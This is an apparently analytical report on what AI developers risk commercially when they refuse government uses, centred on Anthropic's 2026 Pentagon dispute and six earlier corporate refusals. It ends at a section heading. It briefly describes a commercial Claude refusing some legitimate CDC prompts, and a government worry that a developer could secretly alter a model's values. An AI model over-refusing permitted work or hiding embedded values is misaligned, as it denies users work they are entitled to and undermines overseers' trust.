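# When AI Developers Refuse Governments on Safety Grounds: Contracts, Customers and Investors

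## What developers refuse to governments, and how a refusal reaches their income

Some AI developers sell their products to governments but forbid particular uses. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, prohibited the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) from using its products for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill targets without a human. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove both prohibitions from its terms. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The business question is whether a company can maintain such a position or whether it has taken on a growing liability.

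The two sides disagreed about who decides whether a use of AI is safe. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an early ruling in the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while the Pentagon holds that it, and not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* objects to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable, and to mass surveillance because it violates fundamental rights. Better models could therefore remove the objection to weapons but not the one to surveillance.

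### Four ways to refuse

A refusal is a developer's decision not to sell to a government, or to sell only if the government gives up certain uses. Developers can refuse in four ways, which differ mainly in what the developer can do if the government goes ahead anyway.

The simplest refusal is not to sell at all. The developer then has no use to police, but it forgoes the whole contract. The government can still go to a substitute supplier, meaning a rival able and willing to provide what the developer withholds, or it may try to force a sale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised both possibilities with Anthropic at a meeting in February 2026, according to an undisputed account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, and warned that he might use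 the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

A developer can instead sell with limits written into the contract. These limits are usually in a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the models. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller and the end users of other companies' software. It bans weapons development, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent, among other things. For ordinary customers, the company enforces the policy by monitoring use and blocking some outputs as the model produces them, and it can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. The policy also lets Anthropic write looser terms for particular government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards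 adequate.

The Pentagon had looser terms of this kind. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, under a usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded the two disputed uses. Anthropic had hardly any of the enforcement tools it has with commercial customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found, on undisputed evidence, that the limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene.

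So if an official had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to hear of it from somebody else, and then end the contract or sue. Even asking about use could cause distrust, as when an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. The Pentagon later gave that remark as one of its reasons for distrusting the company, although chief executive Dario Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A clause like this mainly restrains customers that intend to honour their contracts. The Pentagon fought hard to remove it, which suggests its officials expected to be bound by it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception.

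Training the model to decline certain requests avoids the problem of visibility, because the refusal happens at the moment of use, wherever the model is deployed. But training can also make a model decline requests that nobody meant it to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which turned down some of its prompts for this reason. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A trained model may also comply with requests it was meant to decline, since models sometimes depart from what their developers intended.

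A buyer can look for trained refusals before it accepts a model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude version with prompts that imitate real tasks, and they can reject a version that refuses them. The government's lawyers worried about refusals that testing might miss, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgments. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so, but the argument illustrates a problem peculiar to trained refusals, which is that a company known for building its values into a product has to persuade a military customer that it has disclosed all of them.

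The last way is to withdraw a service already sold. How much this can achieve depends on where the model runs. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer to comply with new US export restrictions. Although Anthropic was obeying the government rather than refusing it, the shutdown shows that a developer can cut off a commercial service completely. Anthropic could not do the same on the Pentagon's systems, because it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in place there. It could only decline to supply the next model, and the old one would keep working while falling further behind its successors.

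Withdrawal also hurts the customer, who has to rebuild whatever depends on the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. When Hegseth broke with the company on 27 February, he directed it to keep serving the department for up to six months.

### How governments buy AI

A refusal would put little at risk if agencies bought AI only through direct contracts with its developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the company announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

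Agencies also buy AI inside other companies' products. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms. Software firms also build Claude into tools they sell to public and private customers, so an agency may use Claude without ever dealing with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, which makes design software, had built AI features on Claude for products sold to federal agencies, and that it warned shareholders in May 2026 that a lasting ban on Anthropic might harm its government sales.

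Some contractors use a model in their own work. An engineering or consulting firm might use a Claude subscription to write code or draft analysis, then sell the government only the finished report or piece of equipment.

Losing government contracts would directly remove little of Anthropic's income. Spread evenly, the Pentagon agreement came to at most $100 million a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $4.6 billion for all of 2025. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 2% of annual revenue when the dispute began, and about 0.15% at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Mint, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that all of Anthropic's contracts with government agencies together bring in less than 1% of annual revenue.

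Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave much larger figures when he included the other ways a refusal could reduce income. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, he told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from Pentagon work alone. He thought the company could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. Across the whole business, he put the possible loss at "multiple billions of dollars", after allowing for how many customers would interpret the government's orders in the broadest way. Anthropic was seeking an emergency order from the court, so Rao had a strong reason to stress the danger. The court suspended the measures on 26 March 2026, so his forecast was never fully tested. The ordering of the figures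 is still believable, even if the amounts are not exact.

Companies rarely keep one AI model for government work and another for everything else. Suppose a consulting firm earns a tenth of its income from the Pentagon and uses Claude throughout its business. If Claude becomes a problem for the Pentagon work, the firm can stop using it only for that work, or drop it everywhere to be safe. Dropping it everywhere costs Anthropic ten times as much, assuming the firm uses Claude evenly. Anthropic addressed this risk in its statement of 27 February, telling contractors that a designation could lawfully affect their use of Claude only on Pentagon contracts and that all their other use could continue.

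At least one partner switched to a competing model for work outside defence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, made the change to serve the Food and Drug Administration. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the real threat was that cloud companies, consultancies and defence contractors would abandon Anthropic together, which might make it unviable in the United States. Microsoft (2026), a large partner, instead filed a proposed brief supporting Anthropic on 10 March, within days of the designation. Microsoft had its own interests to protect because it sells cloud services to both the government and Anthropic.

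### Where the money is gained or lost

A refusal can affect a developer's income through six channels. The loss of the contract itself is the easiest to measure, because the contract has a stated value and an end date, and that loss cannot exceed what the government would have paid.

Official penalties, which the government imposes as a regulator or sovereign and not merely as a buyer, have no such ceiling. The main one in Anthropic's case was the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, which allows the Pentagon to exclude them from defence work. Its legal force remains unsettled. A district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld a designation in September. The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States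 Department of War*).

Business customers can react without being ordered to. They may worry about their own government sales, or just dislike depending on a supplier in trouble. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that customers could delay purchases, buy nothing, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The warning is a risk factor in Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought the harm possible, not that it occurred. A refusal can also increase income if some businesses prefer a supplier that has shown it will keep its terms under pressure.

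Consumers have no federal contracts to protect. They can subscribe or cancel quickly, and publicity about a refusal may lead them to do either. Each pays little, so the effect on income depends on how many subscribe or cancel and how long subscribers stay.

Staff matter because a developer's models depend on a fairly small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. A refusal may attract people who share the company's reasons and repel those who think it should serve the military without conditions. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. Employees who joined for that purpose might have left if the company had given in.

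Investors take these effects into account when they set the terms for funding a company. Rao said the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Higher financing costs can do more damage than a lost sale to a company that buys computing power years ahead. Investors also respond to everything else about a company, so their reaction to one dispute is hard to isolate.

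### Telling a stable refusal from a liability

A refusal is stable if the company can keep it without losing its competitive position and has no growing reason to drop it. It is a liability if its expected costs exceed its benefits, or if competition and pressure gradually weaken it.

The expected cost of a refusal includes penalties that may never arrive. In a hypothetical case, a refusal forfeits a $100 million contract for certain and carries a one in ten chance of a $3 billion penalty. The expected cost is $400 million, and three quarters of it comes from a penalty that will probably not happen. A company in that position can go years without visible damage and still be carrying a liability. Equally, one frightening month is little evidence of lasting damage if a court then removes the penalty for good.

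A developer's competitive position has to be measured against its rivals, because demand for AI has grown so fast that a developer can multiply its revenue and still fall behind them. If it does fall behind, the cause has to be established before the loss counts against the refusal. Thezvi thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of the quality of its models, with seasonal demand as another possible cause. Thezvi did not cite the Pentagon dispute as a cause.

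A refusal can erode through changes to the contract terms. During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon but kept two, which can look like firmness or erosion depending on whether one focuses on what it kept or what it gave up. If Anthropic later permits autonomous weapons because its models have become reliable enough, it will have followed the position it stated in February 2026. Outsiders might struggle to distinguish that from a failed refusal, in which the company permits them because a rival took the contract.

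A refusal that costs a company under 1% of revenue may still not last. A new chief executive might abandon it, or the company might conclude that it achieves nothing while substitute suppliers do the same work. Even a costly refusal can survive if the people in charge want it and nobody can overrule them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company of roughly this type. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Outside investors who wanted the Pentagon's business back could not easily force the company to reverse its refusal. The founders could still change their minds, and thezvi read the filing as playing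 down how much the company would pay for safety.

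## Earlier refusals by technology companies and what they cost

Technology companies were refusing government requests long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. For six of those refusals, the public record is detailed enough to show roughly how much they harmed the companies. In some cases, the government was trying to buy something. In others, it wanted help from a company that was not selling it anything, so the company risked a court order or bad publicity more than a lost sale.

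### Qwest and the National Security Agency

Qwest, a Denver telephone company, provided local service to 14 million customers in 14 western states. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, took a large contract away from Qwest because he had refused to help with surveillance. If he was right, this is the closest precedent for a government punishing a company's refusal by withdrawing other business. But Nacchio made the claim while fighting a criminal conviction, and the government redacted much of the evidence.

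According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, Nacchio dated the NSA's request to a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the 11 September attacks. Qwest's top lawyer thought the proposed programme was illegal, and Nacchio turned it down. He alleged that the government then withdrew a separate contract worth $200 million. A Rocky Mountain News article, reposted in Infowarrior's *Documents*, values the project discussed at the meeting at $100 million and adds that the NSA awarded the contract to other companies that July.

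There were probably two separate requests, although later accounts often describe this refusal as being about call records. ABA Journal's *Terrorists Not the Only Targets of Government Secret Surveillance*, summarising a New York Times story, reports that the early 2001 request was for access to local switches that carried mostly domestic traffic. Government officials said Nacchio had misunderstood a proposal aimed at foreigners who used the local network.

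The request for call records seems to have come after the attacks. A leaked draft, the NSA Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, reports that the agency asked a "Company E" in early 2002 for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed on 11 February 2002, but its general counsel eventually decided against helping. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Rocky Anderson threatens suit over alleged spying during 2002 Olympics* (2019) reports that Company E is believed to be Qwest. If so, the draft fits poorly with press reports from 2006, in which anonymous sources described Nacchio as deeply troubled that the NSA would not get a court order, and which had his successor ending the talks in late 2004. Both accounts end with Qwest refusing for legal reasons. Its lawyers had reason to worry, because federal law allowed heavy fines for illegally disclosing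 customers' calling records.

The evidence of retaliation is mixed. Nacchio's lawyers told the court that the government had written in a memorandum, based on interviews with the agency's lawyers, that Qwest was denied NSA work as a direct result of his refusal. The government disavowed that statement once the defence pointed it out, according to a filing quoted in *The Prosecutors' Response to Nacchio* on the national security blog emptywheel. The anonymous sources of 2006 also recalled NSA representatives suggesting that Qwest's reluctance might affect its chances of future classified work.

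Prosecutors answered that Qwest did get some of the business. It was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group of companies that won a large NSA computer contract called Groundbreaker in July 2001. James Payne, a witness who attended the February meeting with Nacchio, first said that it had not concerned big contracts, but three months later said that it had concerned Groundbreaker. Based on the available filings, emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) found it unclear whether Qwest lost the business because of the refusal. According to the NSA Inspector General's draft, agency staff told companies after the attacks that taking part was voluntary, though this is the agency's account of its own conduct.

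No court ruled on the question either. In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of 19 counts of insider trading for selling Qwest shares while he knew that the company was likely to miss its targets. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007). Nacchio wanted to argue that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. The trial judge excluded that evidence, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the decision in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2008). The court reasoned that an executive who knows both secret good news and secret bad news still may not trade, so the contracts could not have cleared him even if his claims about them were true. The same ruling ordered a new trial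 because of an error over an expert witness, but the full court reinstated the conviction by 5 votes to 4, according to Compass Lexecon's *United States v. Nacchio*.

The $200 million contract that Qwest allegedly lost was too small to explain the company's collapse. Qwest had forecast revenue of $21.3 to $21.7 billion for 2001, so the contract would have been under 1% of that even if the NSA had paid the whole amount in one year. In September 2001 Qwest cut its forecast by $1 billion, five times the alleged loss. By then its shares had fallen 60% since January, compared with 46% for the Nasdaq index. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later alleged that Qwest had fraudulently reported about $3 billion of revenue. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* makes a similar comparison and reaches the same conclusion.

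### Apple and the FBI

In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, in a dispute that did not involve a sale to the government. After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, agents had seized the phone, which belonged to one of the suspects, Syed Rizwan Farook. It required a passcode, imposed delays between attempts and could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without the delays or the erase function, so that a computer could try every possible passcode.

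Apple published its refusal the same day in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). It noted that it had already given the FBI the data it held and lent engineers to the investigation. It would not write the new software, which it considered "too dangerous to create", because anyone who obtained it could use it on other iPhones. Apple also objected to the order's legal basis, the All Writs Act of 1789. It argued that if the government could use that law to make Apple weaken a phone, the government could also make it build surveillance software.

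The Justice Department told the court that Apple's refusal came from a "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy" (Fortune, 2016). This was probably partly true, since Apple promoted the iPhone as a private device and compliance would have damaged that reputation. But refusing was also a commercial risk. A Pew Research Center survey found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should help the FBI, more than sided with the company (Vanian, 2016, *Public Sides With FBI in its Legal Flight Against Apple*). Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, told a rally to boycott Apple until it complied. No published figure isolates the effect of the refusal or the boycott call on iPhone sales.

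The dispute ended when the FBI found an outside vendor that could unlock the phone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) describes the search. The head of one FBI technical unit began asking vendors for a solution only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. One vendor had already almost 90% completed a method, which it demonstrated to FBI leaders on 20 March. On 28 March, before the judge had ruled on whether Apple had to comply, the government told the court that it had opened the phone and no longer needed Apple's help.

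Some FBI officials wanted more from the San Bernardino case than the contents of one phone. Amy Hess, a senior official, told the inspector general that the bureau saw it as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign over encryption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018). The head of the unit trying to open the phone was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue. The phone held nothing about the plot.

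Apple kept its position without winning in court, and the government did not drop the underlying demand. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 the FBI's director was still asking for a way into encrypted devices, complaining that the bureau had been locked out of almost 8,000 phones the previous year. When Apple faced a similar demand in Britain in 2025, it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption option from British users instead of building a way around it, so those customers bore some of the consequences of its refusal.

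### Google and military AI

Google's case is the most relevant to AI developers because it involved AI sold to the Pentagon and the company later changed its mind. In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, through a contractor called ECS Federal. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

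About 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai objecting to the contract by April 2018, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. By the start of June, more than 6,400 had signed and at least 13 had resigned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*. Google's executives defended the contract, saying the military was using its tools for non-offensive tasks. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would finish the existing work and let the contract lapse in March 2019.

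A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That left room for a good deal of defence business, which Google wanted. The Maven contract had been part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

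The largest contract at stake was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, under which one company would supply cloud computing across the Pentagon for up to $10 billion over ten years. CRN's *Reports* described Google as a likely bidder in June 2018. In October Google announced that it would not bid, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications make it hard to count JEDI as a cost of the refusal, since Google might have lost or stayed out anyway.

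At $250 million a year, Maven would have added about 0.2% to the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $111 billion. JEDI, spread evenly over its term, would have been worth at most $1 billion a year, which was under 1% of Alphabet's revenue but about a sixth of the cloud division's 2018 revenue of $5.8 billion. For the division's managers, who were well behind Amazon and Microsoft, the refusal made an important market harder to reach.

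The government did not punish Google. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir. It awarded JEDI, its main cloud contract, to Microsoft in 2019, cancelled it in 2021 after long litigation, and replaced it with a contract shared among several suppliers. Google competed for the replacement and won a place in December 2022 alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies' work under the contract had a combined ceiling of $9 billion. Google ended up losing little by staying out of JEDI, partly because JEDI never went ahead.

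In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, after six years and eight months. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Employees protested again when Google made a new AI agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) found that their leverage now appeared limited.

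### Face recognition and the police

In June 2020, amid nationwide protests against police violence and racism, three large companies restricted their sales of face recognition within four days. The privacy advocacy group EPIC describes all three announcements in *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year and urged Congress to regulate the technology. Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

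These refusals gave up little revenue. The Associated Press thought IBM's face recognition business was already so small that leaving it was unlikely to affect the company's profits, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. IBM apparently kept supplying police with crime-prediction software, which critics had also accused of racial bias. Amazon and Microsoft did not publish what they earned from selling face recognition to police. Their restrictions applied only to police, so other government agencies could still buy it.

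The government did not visibly retaliate, and it had little need to, because police departments could still buy face recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, whose business depended on these sales. The refusals may have made it harder for police to get the technology from a familiar supplier.

Amazon employees had been pressing the company to scale back Rekognition since 2018, two years before it restricted police use. In May 2021, shortly before the ban was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice", as The Verge reported. Its later service terms kept a narrower-sounding version, which barred police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations but allowed it in searches for missing people. The restriction did not cover all law enforcement, and in early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project involving Rekognition.

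The national law that Microsoft had set as its condition had still not passed by 2024, and that year the company banned American police from using a newer AI service for face recognition under the service's terms. IBM's position has weakened more. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had told Congress in a letter that the company opposed the use of any face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police*. In 2023 IBM took on a British government contract for a biometrics system that included matching faces. IBM could say that this was not the general-purpose product it had abandoned, but the contract shows that the wording of a refusal can leave a company a lot of room to do similar work.

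### Drugs for executions

Drug companies, though not technology companies in the usual sense, have the longest experience of selling a general-purpose product while forbidding one government use of it. American states carried out lethal injections with ordinary medicines, some of which hospitals need every day. The manufacturers could not stop selling those medicines without harming patients, so they tried to control who received them.

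On 13 May 2016, Pfizer announced that it would sell certain drugs only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them for executions, according to ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls*. It had acquired several of these drugs the year before, when it bought the manufacturer Hospira. The Catholic magazine America quoted Pfizer's promise to monitor the distribution of seven products and to act on any breach. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reports that, with Pfizer's announcement, all 25 makers of potential execution drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared their opposition to this use.

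This works much like a usage policy, but it is easier to enforce than Anthropic's arrangement at the Pentagon. A drug maker can trace physical shipments and cut off a distributor that breaks its agreement, and a state prison needs a new dose for each execution. An agency that already has a model on its own systems, however, can run it as often as it likes.

The refusal cost the companies almost nothing in sales. The United States carried out 28 executions in 2015, and even at several vials each, the lost sales would be trivial for a company that had just paid $15.23 billion for Hospira. Refusing probably also protected the companies from publicity about executions, from which a company that sells medicines to doctors and hospitals has little to gain. Pharmacists' professional bodies had also opposed taking part in executions.

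States responded by finding other sources of drugs or other methods of execution. CBS News' *Pfizer blocks use of its drugs for lethal injections* judged that Pfizer's announcement would have limited immediate effect because it strengthened an existing policy. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, states turned to alternative and sometimes illegal sources, which led to lawsuits in many states. Some states got drugs from compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines to order, and some changed the method of execution. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. The manufacturers have kept up their refusal for years, which has made lethal injection slower and more expensive for states but has not stopped executions.

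### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

The most recent case came just before the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to change its terms. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Brad Smith told staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

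Microsoft learned of the use from journalists. Smith said that, out of respect for customers' privacy, the company had relied on its own business records rather than look at the customer's data. But unlike Anthropic with the Pentagon, Microsoft ran the servers, so it could act as soon as it decided that the customer had broken the terms.

Microsoft staff had been protesting for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. Their campaign and the newspaper report both put pressure on the company, so it is difficult to say how much either contributed. Microsoft cut off only specified services to one unit and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It did not disclose the revenue involved, but a contract with a single unit could not have mattered much to a company with revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year.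 The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data soon after the story appeared and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Israel imposed no public penalty on Microsoft.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | What the company refused | Money at stake | Government's response | Commercial effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | Network access, later call records | Contract of $100–200 million, by Nacchio's account | Alleged loss of NSA work, never proved | Small beside Qwest's other troubles | At least until late 2004 |
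| Apple, 2016 | Software to defeat iPhone security | No contract | Court order, dropped after six weeks | No measured effect | No reversal |
| Google, 2018 | AI for weapons and some surveillance | $250 million a year hoped for from Maven; JEDI up to $10 billion | Used other suppliers | Later entry into defence cloud work | Until February 2025 |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Face recognition for police | Very little for IBM; undisclosed for the others | No visible penalty | Probably negligible | Narrow limits outlived the protests |
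| Drug makers, complete by 2016 | Drugs for executions | Trivial | Other sources and methods | Negligible | No general reversal |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some services to one Israeli unit | Undisclosed | No public penalty | None disclosed | No announced reversal |

Revenue explains the pattern fairly well if we count the business a company hoped to win as well as the business it had. Google, the only company here that openly withdrew its pledge, also had the largest market to regain. It could easily have done without the $9 million Maven contract, but the Pentagon's spending on cloud computing and AI was growing, so the pledge cost Google more potential revenue every year. Drug makers faced no similar pressure, because sales of execution drugs were never going to become a large part of their business.

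Anthropic's government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and these cases suggest that a company can bear a loss of that size for a long time. But that share reflects current sales, and if military demand for AI grows as quickly as its suppliers expect, the comparison with Google will become less reassuring.

Whether a government could find another supplier had more effect on how hard it pushed than on whether the company held out. The FBI gave up its case against Apple within days of finding a vendor who could open the phone. The Pentagon could take Maven to another company, so it had little reason to fight Google over it. Qwest, by contrast, controlled the local network in much of the West, and the NSA reportedly told Qwest that it was the only large telephone company holding out. Substitutes make refusal safer, but they also make it easier for a company to conclude that refusing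 achieves nothing. Google's executives could see competitors doing the work Google had declined, which may have weakened its pledge, although the reasons they gave in 2025 concerned international competition.

Nearly every legitimate supplier of the drugs refused, so states could not simply buy from a competitor, and no manufacturer lost business to one. This made each company's refusal easier to maintain. AI developers in 2026 were in a very different position, because several of Anthropic's rivals were willing to sell to the Pentagon.

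Staff pressure often started refusals but was much less reliable at sustaining them. Google gave up Maven within months of the first petition, but employees could not make it keep the pledge that followed. The strength of staff pressure depends on how easily the company can replace people who leave and how many employees still care about the issue, and both can change. Amazon ignored its employees' objections to Rekognition for two years, then imposed a ban within weeks of mass public protests. It kept the ban after the protests had faded, which suggests that a refusal that costs little money can last without much active support.

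Support from customers seems to have lasted longer, because it gave companies a commercial reason to hold their position. Apple's buyers wanted secure phones whether or not they agreed with the company about San Bernardino, and drug makers depended on doctors and hospitals. Qwest's customers and most of its staff knew nothing about the request it refused, so neither group's support explains the refusal. It seems to have survived a change of chief executive because the company's lawyers feared that cooperating was illegal. An AI developer that objects on grounds of safety or principle does not have that legal reason to refuse if the use it forbids is lawful.

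These three explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. Google had the most revenue to gain, the most obvious substitutes and a refusal that depended heavily on staff, so any of the three could account for its reversal. Microsoft's decision was also only 14 months old in December 2026, too recent to compare with a drug policy that had lasted a decade.

### Refusals that never became public

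A comparison like this misses companies that refuse quietly, and there may be many of them. Besides Company E, the NSA Inspector General's draft describes an internet provider that stayed out of the surveillance programme because it was concerned about liability, and another that gave only minimal help. When a further company wanted to consult outside lawyers, the NSA dropped the idea because it thought telling more people was too risky. The draft mentions no penalty for any of them. The public knows about these cases only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the document.

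If quiet refusals usually have no consequences, the public cases exaggerate the danger of refusing. But they could also understate it, because a company that loses a contract after a private refusal may never learn why, or may prefer not to complain about an agency it still hopes to sell to. Qwest's alleged loss became public because its chief executive was facing prison and used it in his defence.

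Most of these companies were also large and had many other sources of income. Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Pfizer could each absorb the loss of a government customer without raising money from investors. Anthropic was growing much faster than any of them but depended on outside funding and sold little besides its models, so the same loss could harm it more.

The governments' responses differed even more. Nacchio alleged that the NSA withheld its own business from Qwest, and the FBI went to court to make Apple write software. Neither agency told other companies to stop using Qwest's or Apple's products. In 2026 the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic as a security risk for refusing, by designating it a supply chain risk, which did not happen to any of the companies in the six earlier cases.

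## How a usage restriction costs a developer its government contracts

When the dispute began, Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave Anthropic a stronger position in American defence work than any rival AI developer. The Pentagon had accepted Claude under terms that excluded autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lost this business because it kept those two restrictions after the Pentagon stopped accepting them. The Pentagon then took about seven months to remove Claude.

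### Anthropic's position before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorised Claude for cloud systems at the highest security levels below classified. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying it was for "prototype frontier AI capabilities" in warfighting and administration. The government-wide offer of Claude Gov came in August. Throughout this period, the Pentagon did not treat the two restrictions as a security problem.

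Much of the military's daily use of Claude ran through Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir operates and that grew out of the project Google left in 2019. Analysts used Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, then passed the data to Claude and other models to help identify possible targets, according to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Maven also relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Replacing Claude would mean rebuilding parts of Maven as well as switching models.

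### The negotiation

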